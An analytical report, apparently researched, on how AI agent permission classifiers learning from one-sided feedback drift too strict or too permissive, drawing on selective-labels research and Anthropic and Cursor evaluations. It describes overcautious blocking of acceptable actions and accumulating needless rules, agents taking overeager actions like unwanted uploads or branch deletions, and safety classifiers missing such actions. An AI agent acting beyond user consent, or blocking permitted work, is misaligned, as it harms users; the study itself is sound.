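Without an assumption about the unlabelled cases, the log gives only a range for the overall refusal rate. In the 1,000-action example, the user might accept all 900 routine actions or refuse all of them, so the rate could be anywhere from 2% to 92%. *Hidden Tails* (2026) develops this approach for rare, large losses, calculating the whole range of risks compatible with the observed outcomes. A range this wide is of little use for setting a threshold, but it accurately reflects how little the 100 answers about sensitive actions reveal about the other 900.

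### How the biased estimate changes the rule

The bias starts to affect behaviour when the system uses the biased estimate to make its next decisions. For example, a crude model might ignore features and apply one refusal rate to every action. After the first 1,000 actions, it would have learned a rate of 20% from its log.

In one version, the system asks about an action if the estimated refusal rate is above 5% and otherwise allows it. With an estimate of 20%, it asks about everything. The user now answers 1,000 prompts, nine out of ten of them routine, and refuses 24.5 on average. The system correctly re-estimates the rate as 2.45%. Because this is below 5%, it then allows everything, including the sensitive actions, and gets no more labels. Keeping the first 100 answers would not prevent this, since the combined rate would be 44.5 refusals out of 1,100, or about 4%. The new rule allows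 24.5 unwanted actions in every 1,000 without asking, compared with 4.5 under the original rule.

In the other version, the system blocks an action if the estimated rate is above 10%. Its estimate is 20%, so it blocks every action, though the user would have accepted an average of 975.5 in every 1,000. It gets no more labels, so the estimate never changes. Both versions started from the same log and stopped learning, but one became far too permissive and the other far too strict.

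A model that distinguished sensitive actions from routine ones would escape the first outcome. After one round of asking about everything, it would have labels for both kinds, with refusal rates of 0.5% for routine actions and 20% for sensitive ones, and it would go back to allowing routine actions and asking about sensitive ones. The same distinction might not help the version that blocks. If its first guess at the refusal rate for routine actions is above 10%, as in the first two rows of the table, it blocks them and never gets the answers that would correct the guess.

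Real permission models use many features, so they are unlikely to fail on all actions at once, but the same failure can still occur within a group of actions that the model treats as similar. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate with a similar weakness, though its purpose is to save computation. A model that needs little computation scores each action an AI agent might take, such as a call to an external tool, and the agent carries out only those that score above a threshold. The outcomes are then used to update the model. An action that scores too low never runs, so it produces no outcome that could raise its score. The proposal therefore allows for exploration when the model is uncertain.

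### Learning only from requests

*Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2022) studies a system that learns the correct decision only when it defers. In its example, the early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, a trainee doctor proposes a diagnosis for each patient, and an automated mediator accepts it, replaces it with its own, or requests a senior doctor's opinion. Each request has a cost but reveals the correct diagnosis. When the mediator accepts or replaces the trainee's diagnosis, it gets no feedback on whether the final diagnosis was right.

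This is similar to the choice between allowing, blocking and asking, except that blocking an action doesn't replace it with another. The mediator also starts with almost no data, and its mistakes matter from the first patient.

Jarrett and colleagues explain that if the mediator follows the obvious strategy of minimizing expected loss for the current patient, even slight overconfidence can stop its requests to the senior doctor and lead to the same mistakes later. Suppose the loss from a request is 0.3 times the loss from a wrong diagnosis. When the model's prediction matches the trainee's diagnosis, the mediator accepts the diagnosis if the model's estimated probability that it is right is above 70%. If the estimate is above 70% but only 60% of such diagnoses are right, the mediator accepts them when it should ask the senior doctor. It is then wrong four times in ten and gets no answer that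 would reveal the errors.

They add that random experimentation, a common remedy in machine learning, works poorly here. In a standard bandit problem, a learner gets feedback on whatever it tries. A mediator that accepts or replaces a diagnosis at random gets no such feedback, so it learns nothing from most of its experiments. A permission system that occasionally allowed an action at random would have the same difficulty unless any resulting harm came to light.

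The researchers' method, UMPIRE, gives a request a lower penalty when the answer is likely to improve later predictions. They compared it with other strategies on six datasets, simulating a trainee who was wrong about half the time. On the Alzheimer's data, they counted how often each strategy accepted a wrong diagnosis in ten runs of 2,000 rounds each.

| Strategy | Wrong diagnoses accepted, average per run |
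|---|---|
| Lowest immediate cost | 305 |
| Lowest immediate cost, plus random requests 10% of the time | 220 |
| Random requests, matched to UMPIRE's request rate | 128 |
| UMPIRE | 90 |

Most of the improvement over the simplest strategy came from making more requests, and the rest came from choosing them well. The expert in these tests always gave the reference answer, but a user who has already answered many prompts may approve something out of habit.

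### Confident answers that nobody checks

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit on the expert's time. A language model answers a stream of questions, and the system either returns each answer or sends the question to a queue for a human expert. The system gets labels only for the questions it defers, once the expert reaches them, so it gets no feedback on whether the answers it returned were correct.

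To measure the model's confidence, the researchers had it answer each question 20 times and counted how many answers agreed. But on a set of medical exam questions, one model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers matched. The system therefore has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of agreement, and it can learn this only from the questions it defers.

In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. Ignoring the queue, a review is worthwhile if the model's accuracy is below 75%. If the true accuracy at one confidence level is 60%, there is a 22% chance that the first three reviewed answers are all correct. A system that relies only on those three answers estimates 100% accuracy, stops sending questions at that confidence level for review, and never records the errors that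 would lower the estimate.

The researchers tested such a system on nine combinations of language model and question set, with 100 runs of 100,000 questions each. They measured regret, the extra loss compared with a system that knew the true accuracies from the start. In all nine, the runs that deferred less had higher regret, with correlations between deferral rate and regret ranging from −0.85 to −0.95. In one combination, the deferral rate ranged from 15% to 31% across runs, and regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. Because these runs used the same model, questions and rule, much of this difference was due to chance in the early labels.

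Saketos and colleagues avoid the problem by using a low estimate of accuracy until there is enough evidence for a higher one. Their formula gives a lower bound of only about 1% after three correct reviews out of three. The bound passes 75% after 49 correct reviews in a row, so the system keeps asking for much longer. In the combination where regret had ranged from 11 to 10,658, this method reduced average regret from 1,141 to 299, and a less cautious version reduced it to 115.

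Underestimates are less dangerous in this model because they lead to more reviews, which correct them. Overestimates persist because they cut off the labels. In a permission system that blocks, estimating the refusal rate too high can also cut off the labels, so bad early evidence can lead to permanent blocking.

### Tests drawn from the same log

A developer would normally check a model on examples held back from training, but if those examples come from the deferral log, they have the same gap. The model that predicts 20% refusals for every action would look perfectly calibrated on the held-back answers, although it overestimates the overall rate about eightfold. All three models in the table of weights would also look perfectly calibrated, including the one that assigns routine actions a higher risk than sensitive ones. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*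 (D’Amour, 2025) describes the underlying problem, which is evaluating a new system with data collected under the system it is meant to improve.

De-Arteaga and colleagues demonstrated this with records from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and only the investigated reports had a recorded outcome, which was whether the child was later placed outside the home. The researchers altered the labels to simulate workers who correctly dismissed many reports. A model trained only on the investigated cases did not generalise to the dismissed ones, and only a test set that included dismissed cases revealed the failure. With the original labels, the model already gave low scores to the reports that workers confidently dismissed, so missing cases do not always lead to bad predictions. A developer cannot tell from the labelled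 cases alone whether the model will fail on the missing ones.

For the altered test, the researchers assumed that workers were right whenever they consistently dismissed a kind of report. That may be reasonable for experienced staff, but a permission system that treated its own consistent decisions as correct would only confirm its existing rule.

Differences between decision-makers can provide some of the missing evidence. In the New York bail data, cases were assigned to judges almost at random, and some judges released many more people than others. Kleinberg and colleagues started with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, whose outcomes were known because they had been released, and asked which of them an algorithm would have jailed to match the stricter judges. The stricter judges' jailing rate was 13 percentage points higher than the most lenient judges', which reduced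 missed court appearances by 18.7%. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction while raising the jailing rate by only 6.3 points.

The method can test the effect of jailing more people, but not of releasing more. A deferral log has a similar limit. Because the log records the user's answers, a developer can use it to test what would happen if the system stopped asking about some of the deferred actions, but not whether the system should start asking about actions it currently allows. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-Makers* extends the use of differences between decision rules to training classifiers, but a personal permission system usually applies only one rule to its user at a time.

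### What two companies tested

Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, have both described how they test their permission classifiers. Developers tuned both systems, and neither company describes a classifier that retrains itself on each user's answers. Anthropic gives every user the same fixed instructions, with three sections that users can edit to list trusted services, actions to block and exceptions. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak at Cursor, reports that developers revised the policy as they learned and had to relabel or rebuild the test cases each time they changed its categories. The two accounts are therefore evidence about how developers choose test cases, not about drift in a system that learns from its user.

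| Test set | Size | Where the cases came from | Error rate of the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary | 10,000 tool calls | Employees' normal use | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Anthropic, overeager | 52 actions | Employees' denials and later flags | 17% wrongly allowed |
| Anthropic, synthetic | 1,000 attempts | Generated attempts to send data outside | 5.7% wrongly allowed |
| Cursor, ordinary | 6,122 labelled rows | About 12 hours of developers' sessions | Not published |
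| Cursor, synthetic | Not published | Generated dangerous cases | Not published |

Of these, Anthropic's set of 52 overeager actions is the closest to a deferral log. It cannot include an overreaching action that an employee approved out of habit if nobody noticed the result, so the 17% is a miss rate only for overreach that people caught.

The miss rate for all overreach is probably higher than 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. People may also overlook cases where consent is unclear, so the set may contain few of them. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a significantly higher miss rate, particularly because some file edits never reach the classifier. The sample is also small. The 17% represents about nine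 of the 52 actions, and even if those 52 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The 10,000 ordinary calls give a better picture of everyday work, because nobody had to object to a call for it to be included. But Anthropic collected the two sets separately, so their relative sizes don't show how common overreach is. The share of blocks that are correct depends on how common it is. At the published error rates, about 68% of blocks would be correct if one action in 100 were overreaching, but only about 9% if it were one in 2,000. A developer who treated every block as evidence of a dangerous action would be making a much larger mistake in the second case.

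Cursor's ordinary cases also came from everyday sessions, but the developers removed repeats of common actions. Removing repeats makes a test set more varied, but it also changes the proportion of each kind of action. If the 900 routine actions in the earlier example were 30 commands that each ran 30 times, only 30 routine actions would remain alongside the 100 sensitive ones. The refusal rate would rise from 2.45% to 15.5% with no change in the user's preferences.

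Gomes and McPeak report that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats in this mode have at least one interruption. These figures measure how often the system intervenes. Nobody can convert them into error rates without knowing which blocked actions the users would have accepted.

Cursor and Anthropic both added synthetic cases because dangerous actions are rare in ordinary use. Cursor's include attempts to read secrets, change production data and follow untrusted instructions. Synthetic cases can supply labels for actions that no user has ruled on, but their difficulty depends on who designs them. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of the synthetic attempts to send data outside and 17% of the real overeager actions. A developer with only the synthetic set would therefore have expected about a third of the miss rate found on the real actions. The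 two sets contain different kinds of action, so the gap does not measure how much easier the synthetic cases were.

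## How one-sided feedback makes a classifier stricter

A classifier can become too strict just because the first few examples of a new kind of action happened to be bad. Suppose a coding agent regularly edits a project's settings file, and the user is satisfied with 80% of the edits. Each time the user keeps or undoes an edit, the system gets a label for whether that edit was acceptable. If the system starts blocking these edits, the user has nothing to keep or undo, so the system gets no more labels.

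### One bad outcome

The system starts with a uniform prior, which means that it initially treats every acceptance rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely. After g good outcomes and b bad ones, it estimates the acceptance rate as

(g + 1) / (g + b + 2).

The system allows the edits only while this estimate is at least 50%. The estimate drops below 50% as soon as bad outcomes (b) outnumber good ones (g), and the system then blocks the edits permanently.

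To find out how often this happens, let r be the probability that the lead of good outcomes over bad ones ever falls one step below its current level. The next outcome is bad with probability 0.2, which is enough by itself. With probability 0.8 it is good, and the lead then has to fall two steps, each with probability r. Therefore

r = 0.2 + 0.8r².

The solutions are 1 and 0.25. The right one is 0.25, because good outcomes are more common than bad ones and so the lead tends to grow. *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, a set of Columbia University lecture notes, derives the general formula for a gambler who wins or loses $1 at a time. If the gambler wins each round with probability p, and p is above one half, the chance of eventually losing a starting fortune of $i is (q/p)^i, where q = 1 − p. The system starts one step away from blocking, so i is 1 and the chance that it eventually blocks is 0.2/0.8,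 or 25%.

The system therefore has a one in four chance of permanently blocking edits that the user usually wants. Most of the risk comes at the beginning, since the chance of a block is 20% after the first outcome and 23.2% within the first three. If the first outcome is bad, the estimate stays at 33% forever, although the true rate is 80%.

The opposite mistake, allowing actions the user usually rejects, doesn't last. If the user accepts a kind of action only 20% of the time, the system may get a good outcome first and keep allowing it. But it then continues to collect outcomes, and the formula for a losing gambler shows that it is certain to block the action eventually.

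If this system handled 100 kinds of action, all with an 80% acceptance rate, it would block about 20 after one outcome each and about 25 eventually, and it would never unblock any of them. This is conservative drift, because the system becomes stricter although neither the user's preferences nor the risk has changed.

The chance of a permanent block depends heavily on the acceptance rate:

| Share of actions the user accepts | Chance that the system eventually blocks them all |
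|---|---|
| 50% or less | 100% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 70% | 43% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 99% | 1% |

New kinds of action are the most likely to be blocked. Once an action with an 80% acceptance rate has had three more good outcomes than bad ones, it has only a 0.4% chance of ever being blocked. A developer who gives the agent a new tool may therefore lose the use of it after one bad result, even though a familiar tool with the same acceptance rate would remain available after many.

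### Asking instead of blocking

If the system instead asks the user when bad outcomes outnumber good ones, it can recover from an unlucky start. Each answer counts as another outcome, and 80% of the answers are approvals, so the system needs 1.7 questions on average to bring the two counts level and resume allowing the edits.

Asking also takes little of the user's time in this example. Over an unlimited period, the system would ask an average of 0.56 questions about each kind of action with an 80% acceptance rate. For 100 such kinds, the user would answer about 56 questions, and the system would end up allowing all 100 kinds. The blocking version asks no questions but permanently blocks about 25 of them.

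These numbers depend on the system seeing the outcomes of the actions it allows, which a permission system usually does not.

### Unequal thresholds

Suppose instead that the system begins by asking the user about every kind of action. It starts silently blocking a kind once refusals outnumber approvals by one, and silently allowing it once approvals outnumber refusals by five. After either decision, it gets no more labels for that kind.

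Columbia University's notes also give the formula for this case. If p is the chance of an approval and q is 1 − p, the probability that approvals take a lead of a before refusals take a lead of b is

(1 − (q/p)^b) / (1 − (q/p)^(a+b)).

With p = 0.8, a = 5 and b = 1, the result is 75%, so the system ends up blocking about 25% of the kinds that the user accepts 80% of the time. With p = 0.2, the result is 0.07%, so it almost never ends up allowing the kinds that the user usually refuses. Other thresholds give very different results:

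| Refusal lead needed to block | Approval lead needed to allow | Blocked, of kinds accepted 80% of the time | Allowed, of kinds accepted 20% of the time | Average questions (80% kinds / 20% kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25% | 0.07% | 5.8 / 1.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 2.9 / 2.9 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 8.1 / 5.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.07% | 25% | 1.7 / 5.8 |

The user's preferences are the same in every row. Unequal thresholds determine whether the system mostly makes false blocks or false allows, and swapping the thresholds makes the other kind of mistake more common.

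A designer may reasonably choose the first row if a false allow can destroy work. Compared with equal thresholds of two, it makes false allows about 80 times rarer and false blocks about four times more common. But the third row gives nearly the same protection with far fewer false blocks, though it requires two or three more questions about each kind of action. Much of the first row's strictness therefore comes from blocking a kind of action after a single refusal.

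Equal thresholds can still produce unequal numbers of mistakes. If the user usually accepts 90 of 100 kinds of action, thresholds of two produce about five wrongly blocked kinds and fewer than one wrongly allowed kind, because there are more acceptable kinds to misclassify.

In every row, the system eventually stops asking. A team that tracked only the number of prompts would therefore think the system had learned the user's preferences, even in the first row, where it blocks a quarter of the usually acceptable kinds.

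The calculation also treats the answers as independent. Real refusals may come in clusters, for example during a week when the user is preparing a release and wants no changes to the settings. Two or three refusals in a row would then be more likely than the formula assumes, and waiting for a larger lead would give less protection. In the first section, a false allow was also 1,000 times as bad as an interruption. With those losses, the system should keep asking about an action that the user refuses 20% of the time, so it stops asking too early whether it then silently allows the action or silently blocks it.

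### The hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Denrell and March described this pattern in people and organisations. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. They show that learners who repeat what worked become biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, especially risky and new ones. A learner can therefore seem cautious by temperament when its caution comes only from its past results.

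Denrell and March found that learning more slowly reduces the bias, but makes the learner persist longer with options that really are bad. The settings-file example has the same trade-off. If the system waits until bad outcomes outnumber good ones by three, the chance of wrongly blocking the edits falls from 25% to 1.6%. But an action the user accepts only 20% of the time would then cause an average of four unwanted results before the system blocked it, compared with 1.3 under the original rule.

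The bias can appear even when a system only samples less after a bad impression, rather than stopping completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner observes two payoffs from an option whose true average is zero. If the average of the two is positive, the learner observes ten more payoffs, and otherwise it observes one more. It then averages all the payoffs it has seen.

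When payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero. The learner's arithmetic is correct, but new observations pull good first impressions toward zero more than bad ones. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more observations lower the expected overall average to about 0.17. If they average −1, the single extra observation raises it only to −0.67.

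This bias shrinks as observations accumulate, unlike the permanent error after a block. It would still matter in a permission system that asked about distrusted actions only occasionally, because it might take months to ask enough questions to correct an early misjudgment.

Denrell also proves that the bias reverses if the learner collects more data when its estimate is low. Hedwig collects its answers this way, because it stops to ask only about the actions it rates lowest. One-sided feedback makes a system stricter only if a low estimate for an action reduces the chance of getting a label for it.

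Careful statistics do not fully remove the effect. Denrell considers Bayesian learners that start from a correct prior and account for how much evidence they have. Their beliefs are right on average. But if the payoffs and the prior are normally distributed and good early results lead to more sampling, more than half of these learners end up with an estimate below the prior's average. A smaller number overestimate by more, which balances the average. Each user of a personal permission system has only one of these learners, so opposite errors in other users' systems do not help them.

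### Experiments on avoidance

In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), Fazio, Eiser and Shook tested how people learn when avoiding something prevents them from finding out about it. In a computer game, 88 students encountered beans of different shapes and markings that either added or removed 10 energy points. The students saw a bean's effect only if they chose to eat it. After encountering each of 36 beans three times, they classified beans as good or bad without feedback.

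The students correctly classified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones. They ate over 60% of all beans in the first round. As the game went on, they ate fewer of the bad beans but no more of the good ones. A student who wrongly believed that a bean was harmful avoided it and kept the belief.

People might also remember losses better than gains, which would produce the same result. To test this, Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment with 208 students, half of whom also saw what each rejected bean would have done. Describing the game as winning points or avoiding losses made no difference. The gap between good and bad beans disappeared among students who saw the extra feedback but remained large among the others, so missing feedback was the main cause.

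Eiser, Fazio and colleagues (2003), in *Connectionist simulation of attitude learning*, had already reproduced the pattern in a small neural network, which has no fear of losses. When they updated the network after every bean, it learned to tell all the good beans from the bad ones. When they updated it only after it ate one, it still recognised the bad beans but missed some of the good ones. In a second version, they separated the network's evaluation of a bean from its choice of action and made it more likely to eat, which removed the difference.

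The network is more like a permission classifier than the students are, though both studies used artificial tasks with equal gains and losses. Denrell also cites evidence from outside the laboratory, including a study that linked the effect to executives' risk-taking. Online reviews can show a similar bias. If people avoid a product with poor reviews, fewer of them write the reviews that could correct its rating.

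### Why a good initial sample may not prevent it

The examples so far treat each kind of action separately. A model that shares evidence between similar kinds can do better, as Ou's gateway did, but it can still get stuck on a kind of action that has little in common with the rest.

Jiang and colleagues prove this for what they call a greedy learner. It fits a model to all its labels, accepts every case that scores above the cut-off, and adds those cases' labels to its data. In their proof, 10% of cases are of one kind and share no features with the other 90%. The learner starts with a random labelled sample that includes all kinds of case, so its initial data are unbiased.

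Suppose this sample contains 100 labels for the unusual kind. The outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 1, and their true average is 0.1 above the cut-off, so the learner should accept these cases. Its estimate has a standard error of 0.1, so it has a 16% chance of falling below the cut-off. If that happens, the learner rejects every later case of this kind and gets no more labels. Labels from the other 90% of cases cannot correct the estimate, so the loss keeps growing for as long as the system runs.

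A larger initial sample makes the error less likely for any given kind of action, and limits it to cases closer to the cut-off. Each mistake then matters less, because the rejected action is only slightly better than the minimum. But the system may repeat the same mistake every day, and more data from ordinary use will not correct it.

The error can also pass from one model to the next. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) describes a lender that overestimates the risk for one group of applicants and so grants it fewer loans. The lender then has less data about that group when training the next model, which can repeat the mistake or make it worse.

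Jiang and colleagues tested the greedy learner on ten public datasets, including records of bank marketing, credit and customer departures. They revealed the labels for 5% of each dataset at the start, and after that only for the cases the learner accepted. They compared the greedy learner with others, including one of their own that accepts more cases when it is uncertain.

The greedy learner can get stuck on realistic data, but it doesn't always. On the bank marketing data, with linear regression and a cut-off at the median, it accumulated a loss of 164, compared with 75 for the researchers' method. With logistic regression, which the researchers retrained only after every 1,000 cases, both methods had a loss of about 23.

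These losses count both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so they don't directly show that the greedy learner was too strict. A comparison between two other methods suggests that strictness was often the problem. One method added random noise that could raise or lower the scores, while the other only raised them. With linear regression and the median cut-off, the method that only raised scores had a lower loss on all ten datasets, but with a higher cut-off it had a lower loss on only six.

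However, Jiang and colleagues cite a study of email spam filtering in which a simple greedy strategy worked better than one that randomly accepted some messages the filter would have rejected. If a model already separates the cases well, deliberately accepting cases it would reject may add more mistakes than useful labels.

### When becoming stricter is sensible

Blocking an action after one bad outcome can even be the best choice the next time it comes up. If acceptance rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, three quarters of the actions with a bad first outcome would have a true rate below 50%. But if the system blocks them all, it can't identify the other quarter, which it could have used for years.

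Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, calculates how much leniency that chance justifies. The best policy accepts cases above a threshold that becomes stricter as labels accumulate, so a well-designed learner should become somewhat stricter.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020), an earlier workshop paper, sets out the argument. A decision-maker faces a stream of similar cases with an unknown success rate. Accepting a case gains 1 − c if it succeeds and loses c if it fails, while rejecting it gains and reveals nothing. If the decision-maker knew the success rate, they should accept whenever that rate was above c. Because the rate is unknown, accepting a case also provides information that may be useful later. Future gains count for slightly less than present ones, discounted by a factor γ per case.

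Let n be the number of labels so far and p̂ the estimated success rate. The value of being in this position is

V(n, p̂) = max{0, p̂ − c + γ · (expected value after seeing one more label)}.

The 0 is the value of stopping for good. The decision-maker should continue if the expected future benefit outweighs any immediate loss. An estimate below c may easily be wrong when it is based on few labels, so another try can be worthwhile, but there is little left to discover once there are many labels. Wei proves that the estimate at which the decision-maker should stop rises with n and approaches c.

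With c = 0.5, γ = 0.99 and the uniform prior from the settings-file example, the system using this formula continues after two bad outcomes in a row and stops after three. For actions with an 80% acceptance rate, the chance of a permanent block is then about 1%, compared with 25% under the simple rule. The simple rule is much too strict early on because it doesn't include the value of learning.

On a fixed set of test cases, Wei's policy would still produce conservative drift. The system might allow an action with an estimated acceptance rate of 45% when it has three labels but block one with the same estimate when it has 300. A team can distinguish this drift from an unlucky start by checking how many labels each block is based on. Under the simple rule, four out of five wrongly blocked kinds of action have only one label.

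Even Wei's policy sometimes permanently blocks a good option, because it gives less weight to later results. Wei shows that a decision-maker who cares instead about the average result over an unlimited period should always keep some chance of accepting, however bad the evidence looks. Whether a permanent block makes sense therefore depends on how long the system will be in use and how much its designers value later results.

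Wei's model has no option to ask, and it assumes every failure is equally harmful. A permission system that followed it literally might let an agent delete several databases to learn whether the user objects. Wei's argument that uncertainty is a reason to keep collecting labels still applies, but a permission system can usually collect them by asking.

### Refusals that spread to similar actions

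A refusal can also make a system stricter about similar actions that the user has never refused, as in the branch example. An approval can likewise make it more lenient about similar actions, so generalisation favours strictness only if the system then blocks the actions that resemble the refused one.

People seem to generalise bad experiences more readily than good ones. In the bean experiments, Fazio and colleagues also showed the students 26 beans that had not appeared in the game. Ten were most similar to a good bean, ten to a bad one, and six were equally similar to both. A neutral judge would have called about half of the 26 beans bad, but the students called about 62% of them bad in the first experiment and about 56% in the second.

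Full feedback did not remove this tendency, although it had removed the difference in learning about familiar beans. More labels may therefore not fix excessive generalisation if the learner gives refusals extra weight. Logistic regression doesn't do this by default, because equally surprising approvals and refusals change its weights by the same amount. A designer can make it do so by counting refusals more heavily, which is tempting when false allows are dangerous.

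Generalising from too few features can have a similar effect. *The role of attentional processes in the emergence and prevention of learning traps* reports two experiments with 324 people, who had to approach or avoid items that brought gains or losses. The correct rule combined two visual features, and participants learned an item's category only if they approached it. Many settled on a rule that used only one feature, so they avoided some items that would have rewarded them.

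Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call such a stable false belief a learning trap. They found that people fell into it despite interventions that should have helped. Liu et al. (2025) add that the trap persists even when people have many opportunities to test their rule, and that people caught in it often fail to notice when the rewards change.

A permission system would be in this trap if it blocked all deletions although its user objected only to those on the shared server. It would never again delete anything the user wanted to keep, and every label it later collected would be consistent with its rule. If the user stopped objecting to deletions on the shared server, the system would collect no labels that showed the change.

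The strongest evidence for this kind of generalisation comes from people in laboratory tasks. For permission models, a participant in the study by Wu and colleagues whose preferences varied by subject provides suggestive evidence. Errors in such generalisation could make a system too strict or too lenient.

### Rules that nobody removes

Developers and users also write rules by hand, often after something has gone wrong. If an agent deletes a colleague's branch, the team may add a rule against deleting shared branches. But a single incident rarely prompts anyone to remove a rule that is no longer needed, because such a rule causes only a series of small inconveniences.

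It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a rule was needed. If a year passes without another deleted branch, the rule may have prevented several accidents, or the agent may never have tried to delete one again. The team has more to lose by removing a useful rule than by keeping a needless one.

Rules that each block a few harmless actions can quickly add up. Suppose a team adds one rule a month, and each rule wrongly blocks a random 1% of harmless actions. After two years, the 24 rules together block about 21% of them. If each rule instead expired after a year unless renewed, and none were renewed, at most 12 would be in force at once, and they would block about 11%. This difference can appear even if the user's preferences and the underlying risk stay the same.

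This arithmetic describes a possible process, and the actual rate will depend on the product. Adding one rule, such as Anthropic's credential rule, does not show that rules accumulate, since developers may loosen others at the same time. To measure accumulation, a team would need to record every rule added and removed across many versions, and how many harmless actions each one blocks.

In some designs, such as the two proposals that Michael and Roesner describe, users cannot reverse a policy update. A refusal given after one alarming incident would then remain in force even after the user had stopped worrying about it.

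## How the same feedback can make a classifier more permissive

A permission system can become too lenient in much the same way it becomes too strict. When it silently allows an action, it usually stops getting labels for that action, just as it does when it blocks one.

Suppose a coding agent sometimes uploads project files to an outside service, and the user would refuse 80% of these uploads. The system asks about each upload until approvals outnumber refusals, then allows all later ones. Approving the first upload is enough to trigger this, and there is a 20% chance that the user does so. By the gambler's-ruin formula, the chance that approvals ever outnumber refusals is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. The system then allows every upload, although the user would refuse four out of five. In the other 75% of cases, it keeps asking, so the user can still stop each unwanted upload.

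This is permissive drift, and it can happen even when the user almost always objects. If the user refuses 99% of the time, there is still a 1% chance of approval, which may be too high if the action can destroy work.

### When silence counts as approval

An allowed action, unlike a blocked one, can do visible harm, which can serve as a late label. Suppose the user discovers and reports 5% of the unwanted uploads. If the system learns only from these reports, it starts asking the user again after the first one. By then the agent has made 20 unwanted uploads on average.

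The outcome is much worse if the system also counts every upload without a complaint as an approval. Only 4% of all uploads lead to a complaint, so the system records the other 96% as acceptable. It then has about a 4% chance of ever asking again. It would be certain to ask again only if at least 62.5% of the unwanted uploads led to complaints.

### What Claude Code users approve

The upload example assumes that the user answers every prompt carefully. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, which suggests that many approve prompts without considering them carefully.

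A 97% approval rate could come from a careful user who objects to 3% of commands, or from a careless user who objects to 15% but notices only one in five of those. The lower approval rate for plans suggests that people do push back when they read something properly. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a routine command, and rejecting one may be a way to ask for changes.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is more informative because the right answer was known. Only 13.6% of the testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The company's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed six that testers had refused, and both the testers and the classifier allowed the remaining 110.

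Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default in its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. These weaknesses make the exact figures uncertain, but they are unlikely to account for a miss rate of 86%.

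The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model labeled 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users were not assigned to these modes at random, so the sessions may have differed in other ways.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules such as one allowing all Python commands, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

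Such a rule permanently allows the uploads, as the system's own decision would, but the user makes the choice. The user may have considered it carefully or may just want to stop the prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of a permission tool, reports that 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. Wang and colleagues warn that these choices relieve fatigue while quietly expanding what the agent may do. Claude Code's auto mode now sets aside the broadest allow rules, so Anthropic does not treat them as reliable evidence of what the user wants.

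### Habit, trust and missing information

Habituation is the decline in attention to prompts after many similar ones. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports it in a three-week experiment with people installing apps on their phones. Participants heeded permission warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance. According to Temple University's article about the research, also titled *Tuning out security warnings*, nearly 80% of people who saw the changing warnings still behaved safely at the end of the three weeks, compared with 55% of those who saw the usual ones. If the warnings' appearance can change people's answers this much, those answers don't measure preference alone.

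Developers describe the same thing in the survey by Salerno and colleagues. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another described generating code without reading it when a delivery was due in three hours. Yet 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully. These figures are self-reports from volunteers, who may not notice how little attention they pay.

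The survey also suggests that some approvals are better evidence of a user's wishes than others. Most respondents (76.6%) said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, so an approved deletion may be better evidence than an approved file read. The agent's environment also mattered, with 82.2% more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated one. An approval given there can be sincere, but a system that applies it to a live database will be too permissive.

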